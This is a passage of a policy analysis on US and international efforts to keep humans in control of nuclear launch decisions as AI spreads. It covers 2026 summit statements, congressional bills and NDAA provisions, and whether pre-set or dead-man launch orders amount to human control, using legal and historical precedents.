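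China's account of the meeting also contained the line "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks this echoes the 2024 Lima sentence. The new line covers far more technology, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or identify a decision that a human must make. Lonergan notes that the new dialogue and channel have no enforcement or verification, and regards them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The incident channel resembles the hotline Jiang proposed, but there is no evidence that his proposal inspired it.

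Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. A week before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 20 November, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

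If Bessent's account is right, this is the broadest understanding so far between the two countries. A nuclear strike is plainly a major military action, so an AI system could not launch one by itself. The new formula is weaker than the old one in other ways. Bessent described AI making decisions with humans "involved", while the Lima sentence gives humans control. His formula also applies only to advanced AI, so it would not cover a simple sensor trigger, which the Lima sentence arguably does. It also comes from a television interview, not from matching readouts. Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but that statement is more general. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that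 neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The status of the Lima sentence is therefore uncertain. Trump's officials have not publicly disowned it, and they have repeated the broader American promise at the United Nations. But the accounts of their summits with China use wider and vaguer language about AI instead of the 2024 wording.

The Shenzhen summit also offered a chance to bring in Russia. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders and issued the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026). They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other main subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies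 and the reach of international courts, but does not list human control of nuclear launches. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt, set no date for it.

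## What has the US Congress passed or proposed?

Congress has enacted one provision on AI and human control of nuclear weapons, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which contains a single sentence of policy. Only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas a president can drop a posture review or a summit statement alone. Since 2023, members have also introduced at least seven bills that would restrict AI in nuclear weapons or in weapons generally, but none has become law.

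A bill has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Most bills never reach a vote and expire when the two-year Congress ends, so sponsors try to attach their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending. Congress has enacted one for 65 fiscal years in a row, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. Each chamber writes its own version, and negotiators then agree on a common text. They can drop a provision that appears in only one version without a separate vote on it.

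### The 2023 ban on spending

Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed the first ban in spring 2023. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have prohibited spending federal funds to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban would have covered funds for "any fiscal year", so Congress would not have had to renew it.

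Congress often legislates through spending bans because the Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money in ways a statute forbids face discipline and, if they did so knowingly, fines or prison. A spending ban therefore has most of its effect years before any crisis, when contracting officers, engineers and Pentagon lawyers would have to ask whether they could lawfully pay for a system. It would not rely on a court to stop a launch.

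The ban was weak because it covered only money spent "to use" such a system. The section's heading refers to deploying nuclear weapons with autonomous systems, but the ban itself does not mention deployment, development or testing. The Pentagon could have argued that it was free to build and even install an automatic launch system, since nobody "uses" the system to launch a weapon until the weapon fires. On that reading, the ban would apply too late to prevent a launch. The sponsors could reasonably have answered that leaving a launch system switched on is a way of using it, but a few more words in the bill would have removed the doubt.

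The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons. The definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They specified the version in effect on the day of enactment so that the Pentagon could not narrow the ban by rewriting its own directive.

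Despite the bill's title, this definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so it could have covered a simple trigger wired to sensors as well as a modern AI system. But American planners choose nuclear targets long in advance, and a machine that fired missiles at targets already loaded into them would engage targets without "selecting" any. Read literally, the definition would exclude such a machine, and the ban would not apply to it. Software that assesses an attack or recommends a response would also fall outside the definition, because it is not a weapon.

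The second definition, of meaningful human control, is more useful. The sponsors defined it as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". A system had to meet both conditions to be exempt from the ban. None of the American posture review, the three-power paper or the Lima readouts defines human control or mentions the time of use.

However, the definition requires a person to control the time of use, but does not require anyone to act, or to know the circumstances, when the weapons fire. A president who orders a launch for three o'clock controls when it happens. If the president instead sets a machine to fire whenever its sensors report certain events, the time depends on the enemy's actions and on the sensors. On the more natural reading, nobody has controlled the time of use in that case, and the ban would apply. A government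 lawyer could still argue that choosing the trigger is a way of controlling the time.

The sponsors added a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force, that "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should not be made by artificial intelligence". Unlike the ban, this statement mentions AI and the launch decision itself. The sponsors also argued that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control could not comply with the laws of war. In support, they quoted the posture review and the State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI, including the nuclear clause that the department dropped later that year.

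Tech Policy Press' tracker of technology legislation lists only one step for the Senate bill, its introduction on 1 May 2023 (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, Markey and Lieu had helped to get a much milder provision into a defence bill. That provision became section 1638, which omits the spending ban and the two definitions.

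### What section 1638 requires

President Biden signed the fiscal 2025 defence act in December 2024. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* opens with a sense of Congress that is mostly favourable to AI. Lawmakers wrote that AI could strengthen the security of "critical strategic communications and early warning networks", make planning more efficient to reduce collateral damage, and improve computer models of stockpiled weapons. They added that the government must take "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

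In its policy statement, Congress said that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and listed three areas where that could happen: the way weapons function, the way forces check that a message really comes from their commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

"Positive human actions" is a stricter requirement than human "involvement" or "oversight", because failing to object is not a positive action. The plural suggests that Congress had several acts in mind, such as sending the order and turning the keys, but the section does not define the phrase or list the actions.

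The phrase applies only to the "execution" of the president's decisions. Congress assumed that the president would make the decision and did not separately require it. The policy therefore protects the missile crew's key turn more clearly than the president's choice, even though fear of a machine choosing to start a nuclear war prompted the campaign for the provision. The policy also leaves out the assessment of an attack, where Congress welcomed AI two paragraphs earlier. And because it refers to "artificial intelligence efforts", it probably doesn't cover older kinds of automatic trigger.

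Even within that scope, the sentence has little force. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise a principle, whereas a prohibition would have said "shall not" or "may not" and named a specific act. Congress also gave no official a duty, set no deadline, required no report and provided no money. If the Pentagon replaced one of the two officers in a missile crew with software, critics could say this compromised the principle, and the Pentagon could reply that the remaining officer still turned a key. A court would be unlikely to settle the dispute, because judges generally treat a statement of policy as a guide to reading the rest of a law, not as a command. If the law had instead barred spending on any system with fewer than two human votes, the Pentagon's own lawyers would probably have stopped the project.

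Still, the sentence has some value. A new president cannot delete it the way he or she could delete a line in a posture review. Members of Congress can quote it when they question generals, and officials can cite it in internal arguments against an unwise project. It also gave later sponsors a text to build on.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section as keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control", but the enacted sentence does not mention authorisation. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the section with staff of both armed services committees, leading a coalition that included former defence officials and arms control experts. It credits Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs with championing the section in Congress. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of the group, pointed out that until then there had been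 "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems", which makes the section the first such law.

### The bills of June 2026

Interest revived in 2026, when the Pentagon was using AI in military operations and quarrelling with Anthropic over limits on its use. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, and again on the first day of the war with Iran. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and gave it 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the rule the 2023 sponsors had borrowed from.

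Senate Democrats introduced four bills between 2 and 8 June, just before the Senate Armed Services Committee met to write its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The timing suggests they wanted to influence the committee more than to win separate votes.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the broadest limit on AI in nuclear weapons. Her bill would ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban would apply to the years of planning that produce the president's options. The 2023 bill also covered target selection, but it restricted only autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control. Gillibrand's ban could cover an ordinary planning tool whose suggestions officers review. If so, it would conflict with section 1638, in which Congress welcomed the prospect of AI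 making planning more efficient.

Gillibrand's bill would also create a category of "high-consequence" AI, defined as any use that the defense secretary designates as presenting heightened risk, "including any use" relating to nuclear command, control, and communications (U.S. Senate, 2026). The text is unclear about whether nuclear uses belong to the category automatically or only after the secretary designates them, though they were presumably named so that they would be included automatically. The wording is broad enough to cover a tool that sorts sensor data for NORAD as well as one that sends launch orders.

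The other three bills were about military AI in general. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), on which Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, would set rules for "human judgment in the use of force" when the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would set design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Debrief, apparently describing Schiff's bill, reports that the Pentagon would have to designate an accountable commander for each engagement involving such weapons, and that this commander would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

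The international promises don't specify which human is in control, and naming a commander would settle that. But making one commander accountable for a whole engagement would suit a drone strike better than a nuclear launch, in which the president and the crews have separate responsibilities.

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the bill with the best prospects. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that drafts the defence budget. Their bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the Pentagon to deploy AI so that operators can "detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors" and can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that do not behave as intended. This wording closely follows the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Pentagon would also have to sort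 its autonomous weapons and AI tools by how much human judgment each needs to reduce the risk to its personnel and to civilians.

An off switch puts a human on the loop, meaning that a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. That is a sensible minimum for a drone, but it would be a poor safeguard for nuclear missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. A bill that relied mainly on supervision therefore needed a separate, stricter rule for nuclear weapons.

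The Arms Control Association lists a proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan among that season's bills on autonomous weapons and military AI.

### The Senate committee's prohibition

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act. Most of the draft's AI language came from the Coons-Reed bill, but it also included substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The Republican majority accepted these provisions into the base text, so they had support in both parties before the committee voted on the whole bill.

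For weapons in general, the committee kept the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but tried to specify what it requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. They would need adequate data to monitor it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The committee also proposed a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

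The committee's text would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association calls this a categorical ban, and it has no exception for systems under meaningful human control. For other lethal force, the text would bar AI only when the Pentagon uses it "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

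If enacted, this would be the first American law to forbid a machine from deciding on a nuclear launch. It improves on section 1638, which took the decision for granted and contained no prohibition. It covers both autonomy and AI, so the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by arguing that a simple sensor trigger is not intelligent. Unlike the wording of the 2023 bill, the quoted phrase applies whether or not a machine "selects" its targets.

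The ban is narrower than American policy in other ways. It covers the decision to initiate a launch but, unlike the posture review, does not cover informing the president or executing the order. It would therefore permit an automatic link from the Pentagon to the silos. The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

It is less clear whether the ban covers AI that advises on a launch. The Arms Control Association paraphrases it as barring the use of AI "for" a launch decision. That might include software that recommends a strike to the president, who would be using it for that decision. Most lawyers would probably read the ban more narrowly, as a rule about who or what decides. The broad reading could rule out AI in early warning, which Congress praised in 2024, and a committee that wanted to maximise the military's use of AI is unlikely to have intended that.

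The word "detonation" extends the ban beyond firing, so it could apply to a weapon already in place or in flight, such as a bomb aboard an aircraft. The ban is on machines making the decision to initiate a detonation. It does not seem to cover the fuse that sets off a warhead at a preset height, though a very literal reading might include it, because a fuse carries out a decision that somebody has already made.

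Enforcement would be uneven. The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that AI systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year. Operational tests could not easily cover a launch decision in any case, because they would have to reproduce the conditions of a nuclear war.

### Objections to a statutory ban

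The 2023 bill would write into law a policy the Pentagon already had, as The Verge pointed out when the bill appeared. Critics can call a ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons redundant, because no administration has proposed allowing it. The sponsors acknowledged the overlap in the bill's findings, where they quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's advice to affirm existing policy publicly and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. On that argument, repeating the policy in law makes the American position more credible to those governments.

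In June 2026, Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The order did not mention automating nuclear launches, but it showed how quickly a president can reopen the Pentagon's own rules on autonomy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision, if it became law, would "effectively override" the order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from decisions to kill. That is probably too strong for non-nuclear weapons, because requiring "appropriate" judgment leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The description fits the nuclear ban better, since that ban has no such qualifier.

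The constitutional objection to requiring human control of nuclear launches rests on Article II, which makes the president commander in chief. Defenders of presidential power argue that Congress may decide which weapons to buy but may not direct how a president fights with them. A rule on how launch decisions are made could look like an attempt to direct a battle. The objection is most serious if a statute forbids automation when a president has a military reason for it, such as evidence that an enemy could kill every eligible successor in one attack.

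Article I gives Congress control over spending and the power to make rules for "the government and regulation of the land and naval forces". Congress has used these powers on nuclear weapons before. For about ten years from 1993 it barred research that could lead to the production of new low-yield warheads, and several more recent defence acts have barred spending to lower the alert level of ICBMs. Rules about alert levels are close to rules about launch procedure, and presidents have signed those acts into law.

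Lawyers usually analyse such conflicts using the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president who defies the will of Congress acts with power "at its lowest ebb". By that reasoning, a clear prohibition would constrain a president more than the statement of policy in section 1638, which a president could more easily claim to be following. But a president who defies Congress still has some power, and the Supreme Court has never decided how much of nuclear command Congress may regulate.

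The proposed bans would also restrict the president less than the constitutional objection implies. A president could still order any strike at any time, without the agreement of Congress or anyone else. Markey and Lieu's separate Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would bar a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war. The constitutional objection to that bill is much stronger because it would take a choice away from the president, whereas a rule against machines making launch decisions arguably protects the president's authority. Gillibrand's targeting ban falls between the two because it would limit how the president's staff may prepare the options.

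The third objection is that a ban would deprive the United States of a possible response if warning times shrank further or an adversary automated its own forces. Lowther and McGiffin's argument for an automated American system implies this objection, although it predates the bills. The texts partly address it by leaving most military AI alone. Section 1638 encourages the use of AI in warning networks, and the Senate committee rejected or omitted the broadest nuclear restriction proposed. Congress also passes a defence act every year and could change the rule if necessary. It could not do so within the minutes of an attack, but the Pentagon could not design and test an automatic launch system in that time either.

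The opposite worry is that once Congress has written "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, the Pentagon can meet its legal duty with a standard that it largely interprets for itself. Anyone who later sought a stricter standard would have to overcome the argument that Congress had already dealt with the subject.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main rule relevant to nuclear weapons |
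|---|---|---|
| Markey-Lieu-Beyer-Buck bill, 2023 | Expired | No money to use an autonomous weapons system for a nuclear launch, or for selecting or engaging its targets, without meaningful human control |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Law | AI should not compromise the principle of positive human actions in executing the president's decisions |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Introduced | No AI in nuclear targeting |
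| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA | Approved in committee | No AI or autonomy for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation |

### The House bill and the deadlock over Iran

The House wrote its own version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800. Madeline Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) compares the House and Senate versions on technology and procurement. She finds that the House was more willing to help industry and encourage innovation, while the Senate at times took "a more rigid approach". Strict rules on AI are more consistent with the Senate's approach than with the House's.

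Some House members also wanted such rules. On 16 July, Beyer, Jacobs, the Republican Tom Barrett and the Democrat Valerie Foushee introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House committee had finished its work on the NDAA six weeks earlier, which suggests that H.R. 8800 did not already contain what they wanted. Beyer had been a sponsor of the 2023 nuclear ban, and Jacobs had championed section 1638.

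A bipartisan bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The word "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because oversight alone would satisfy it, even by a supervisor who never intervenes. The bill's more original requirement is that, for five years, commanders check any AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI. This resembles confirming a satellite warning by radar, although an independent check on a target does not show whether an attack is really under way. Missile defence would be exempt.

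The sponsors introduced the proposal as a separate bill. Six days later, the House passed the defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212. The committee had approved it by 44 to 12. Between those two votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House rejected the first set of rules for debating the bill and narrowly accepted a second. Under the second set, the House would send the bill to the Senate together with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. A provision on human control could therefore fail because of disputes that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

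The defence bill also met opposition in the Senate. The Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it even though it contained his own provision. He objected to its $1.15 trillion price and to Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, ten votes short of the 60 it needed, and the senators who had written its rules on AI were among those holding it up. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the defeat to opposition to the administration's handling of the war. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said his party would not treat the bill as "business as usual" while the war continued without authorisation.

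By December the two parties were looking for a way to end the impasse. On 3 December John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, took a procedural step towards a large package combining the NDAA, a farm bill and temporary government funding. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace munitions. Thune said the NDAA had "come together" well enough to pass if attached to a larger bill.

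Four days later the package was still in doubt. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that House Republican leaders preferred a bill that only funded the government. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Thune said that committees of both chambers and both parties had agreed on the bills in the package. This suggests that the package included a negotiated text of the NDAA, but does not show whether that text kept the ban on AI launch decisions.

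The delay is not unusual. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the defence act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and 7 December was 67 days in. The firm deadline is 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills expire. If the ban fails this year, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House. Most House support for limits on military AI has come from Democrats, so the new House would be more receptive to the ban.

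## Does an order given in advance count as human control?

None of the official promises sets a limit on how long before a launch a person may make the decision. A government with a dead-man design could therefore say that it was keeping its promise, because its leader had chosen the rule that the machine follows. Its argument would run like this:

1. A leader with the authority to order a launch decides that the weapons shall fire if a certain condition holds.
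2. The condition holds.
3. Carrying out a conditional order needs no new decision once its condition holds.
4. So when the weapons fire, a human has made the decision to use them.

A defender of dead-man designs can argue that an order given in advance is still a human decision. People often give conditional orders, and when a bank pays a customer's rent under a standing order, nobody thinks the bank made the decision. Every nuclear launch also involves some delay. A submarine's missiles leave twelve minutes or more after the president gives the order, but the president still made the decision. If that delay is acceptable, the defender can ask why a delay of twelve days or twelve years would not be.

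The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the argument has to show that a premise is false or that a human can make a decision without controlling its outcome.

### What the machine checks

The leader in this argument gives an order that depends on an event, such as an enemy destroying the government with nuclear weapons. No sensor detects that event. The trigger Soviet engineers designed would have registered the physical effects of explosions. Those readings and a dead communication line are a proxy, something that usually accompanies the event and is easier to measure. If the proxy appears without the event, the machine fires even though the leader's condition has not been met.

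A defender can reply that the leader ordered a launch based on the readings, knowing that they were imperfect. This answers the objection but changes what the leader chose. Someone willing to order "retaliate if they destroy us" might hesitate over "launch if these instruments report an explosion and the line is dead". Whether a leader agreed to the second order depends partly on whether anyone had explained the difference.

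American officials have had similar doubts about much better instruments. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, opposed firing silo-based missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings, because he distrusted the warning systems. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, published his memorandum. Under the plan he opposed, the president would still have given the order.

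Perfect sensors would not be enough either, because leaders write conditions that cover cases they did not have in mind. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes secret American orders, codenamed Furtherance, for senior commanders to follow if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

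On 14 October 1968, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended changing the orders so that commanders could make a limited response against one country and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said, "This was dangerous," according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting with the President* (1968). President Lyndon Johnson approved the changes the next day.

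Johnson had approved the earlier orders himself in March 1964, understanding them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's and Kennedy's. If a Soviet attack had killed him in 1967, his instructions would have called for destroying China as well, which he presumably did not want. A human had made that decision in advance, and it alarmed Johnson's advisers when they reviewed it.

The Furtherance orders also cast doubt on the premise that carrying out a conditional order needs no new decision. That premise holds only if the condition is so exact that nobody has to interpret it, and making a condition more exact moves it further from what the leader cares about. A machine can check whether air pressure has passed a set level and a line has been silent for ten minutes. An order to retaliate if an enemy has destroyed the government is closer to what a leader means, but somebody has to judge whether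 that has happened, who did it and whether they did it on purpose.

### Changing the order

A leader who switches on a launch system on Monday and leaves it on until Friday is arguably renewing the choice each day, as long as the leader knows the system is on and can switch it off. Similarly, payments under a standing order remain the bank customer's own choice largely because the customer can cancel the order.

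But a dead-man system launches only after the leader stops sending the signal that prevents a launch, and a leader who cannot send that signal probably cannot cancel the order either. The system would then launch even if the leader no longer wanted it to, for example because the enemy had offered a ceasefire in the last hour or the leader had learned that the first explosion was an accident.

The law on naval mines has the opposite default to a dead-man launch system, in which weapons become dangerous when control is lost. A mine is a clear case of force set in advance, since the people who lay it do not see the ship that hits it. The governments that wrote the 1907 Hague Convention on mines, reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, accepted this and let anchored mines stay live as long as they stayed in place. But they banned laying unanchored contact mines unless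 the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

Governments have not agreed on a comparable rule for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding limits (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

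### Who is responsible if the proxy is wrong?

The spring gun, a firearm that goes off when somebody disturbs a wire, is a close parallel from ordinary criminal law. Its owner sets it and leaves, and it fires at whoever comes. In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who had known there were spring guns in a wood could not sue over his injury. The public protested, and in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns, except in a dwelling house at night. Both the ban and the exception survive in section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*.

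In May 1970 Don Ceballos of San Anselmo, California, wired a pistol to his garage door after someone had tried to force it. Two days later it shot an unarmed 16-year-old boy in the face as he opened the door. Ceballos argued that because he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person, he could also do so indirectly. The Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this argument, which is very close to the one for advance launch orders. In *People v. Ceballos*, Justice Burke (1974) wrote that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". He added that under Ceballos's rule guilt would depend on luck, since the gun's owner cannot know who will open the door.

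Such a mistake occurred in England in 2006. Nigel Cockburn had rigged a steel plate with about 20 four-inch nails to swing down when anyone opened his shed. It struck an army officer who was lawfully searching the property and had put an arm across his face. Cockburn was treating anyone who opened the door as an intruder. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction in *Cockburn, R v* (2008) and confirmed that it was enough for him to have recognised the risk of death or serious injury.

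In both cases, the courts treated the person who set the trap as the one who inflicted the injury. This supports the claim that a leader who sets a launch rule has made the decision to launch. But a person can be fully responsible for a result without having controlled it when it happened. Justice Burke objected to trap guns because of this lack of control, since Ceballos had given up the chance to see who was at the door. Similarly, even if historians showed that a dead leader was entirely to blame for a mistaken launch, that would not mean anyone had controlled it.

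The comparison is limited because these courts weighed a life against property, whereas a government would weigh the risk of a mistaken launch against the chance of deterring an attack on the whole country. The English exception for houses at night also suggests that lawmakers will tolerate a trap when the danger is high and innocent visitors are rare. A government could similarly defend a system that it arms only in a severe crisis. But broken links and confusing sensor readings may be more common in a crisis, whereas innocent visitors are rarer at night.

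### Can silence be a decision?

Suppose officers tell a president that a launch will go ahead at ten past three unless she objects. If she understands this, has a working telephone, thinks about it and stays quiet because she wants the launch to happen, she has made a decision. The chair of a meeting likewise treats silence as agreement after asking whether there are any objections.

English law treats some omissions in this way too. Under the 1861 Act, someone who "knowingly and wilfully" leaves in place a spring gun that another person set counts as having set it. By the same reasoning, a new president who knowingly left an armed launch system on would share responsibility for it with the predecessor who armed it, but a new president who did not know about the system would not.

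When a leader's silence triggers a launch under a rule set in advance, the silence is only a sign that something has happened to the leader. A dead leader can't make a decision, so if anyone made one, it was the living person who set the rule earlier. People also carry out a will because its author has died, so a defender might compare the rule to a will. But a will has living executors, and a court can correct them if they misread it.

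Another difference is that the authority to launch nuclear weapons passes to someone else when a leader dies. In March 1964 Johnson's military aide noted that commanders who were "unable to get President" would turn to the vice president, and otherwise to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and Burr points out that the speaker of the House was legally next in line, so even Johnson's staff had the order of succession wrong. A machine that fired when the president fell silent could launch even though a living successor was entitled to decide against it. To avoid this, it would have to track who the successors were and check that all of them were silent.

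In the last case, the leader's communication link has failed. The leader may be trying to forbid the launch, but the machine treats the silence as consent.

In all these cases, the launch system receives no signal. Silence indicates a choice only if the person would have sent a signal after choosing differently. This is true of the president with the working telephone, but not of the leader who is dead or cut off. Silence can therefore be a decision, but a launch system cannot distinguish deliberate silence from silence caused by death or lost communications.

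### Eisenhower's advance orders

President Dwight Eisenhower also worried that an attack might leave nobody able to reach him, and he gave his advance orders to people. In April 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation covering attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Wellerstein (2020) notes in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* that an early draft left it to "the judgment of the operational commander" whether there was time to ask the president.

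The wider authorisation could not take effect until officials had written detailed instructions for commanders, which took until about December 1959. Much of the surviving discussion is about what should count as an attack. One draft gave the example of a submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. Gray's account of a September 1958 meeting, *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, records that the president was "quite emphatic" in rejecting this example. Eisenhower said there were other ways to deal with a submarine, and compared the case to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea.

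The draft also allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet and Chinese bloc. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, asked whether the attacker might come from the Middle East (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). Both men noticed that a commander could meet the written condition in a situation that did not call for nuclear weapons.

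Eisenhower was most cautious about retaliation. He refused to approve the paragraph on it unless commanders had a way to authenticate an attack, and he wanted it clear that a commander "in fact knew" one had taken place. He mentioned Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for real news. He also insisted on personally approving the commanders who would hold this authority.

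The final instructions reflect these concerns. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, that no one was to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority would lapse as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. Other papers at the National Security Archive show that, except in air and sea defence, commanders had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as the survival of their commands allowed.

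The instructions to the commander in the Atlantic allowed him to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" if he had tried every available means of contact and found communication impossible. Large parts of the Office of the Historian's version, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, are still blacked out, so there may have been further conditions. He also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be ordered to turn back before they reached their targets, so there would have been some time to recall them if he had wrongly inferred an attack from silence.

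Eisenhower decided in advance which officers could order a launch if he was out of reach. Those officers would have judged at the time whether that condition held and whether to fire, so his orders are a poor precedent for a machine that judges the condition itself. But Johnson's Furtherance orders show a weakness in relying on people. An officer who followed them to the letter in 1967 would have attacked China, no matter how well he understood the situation.

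### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 and others used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them. It became popular before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

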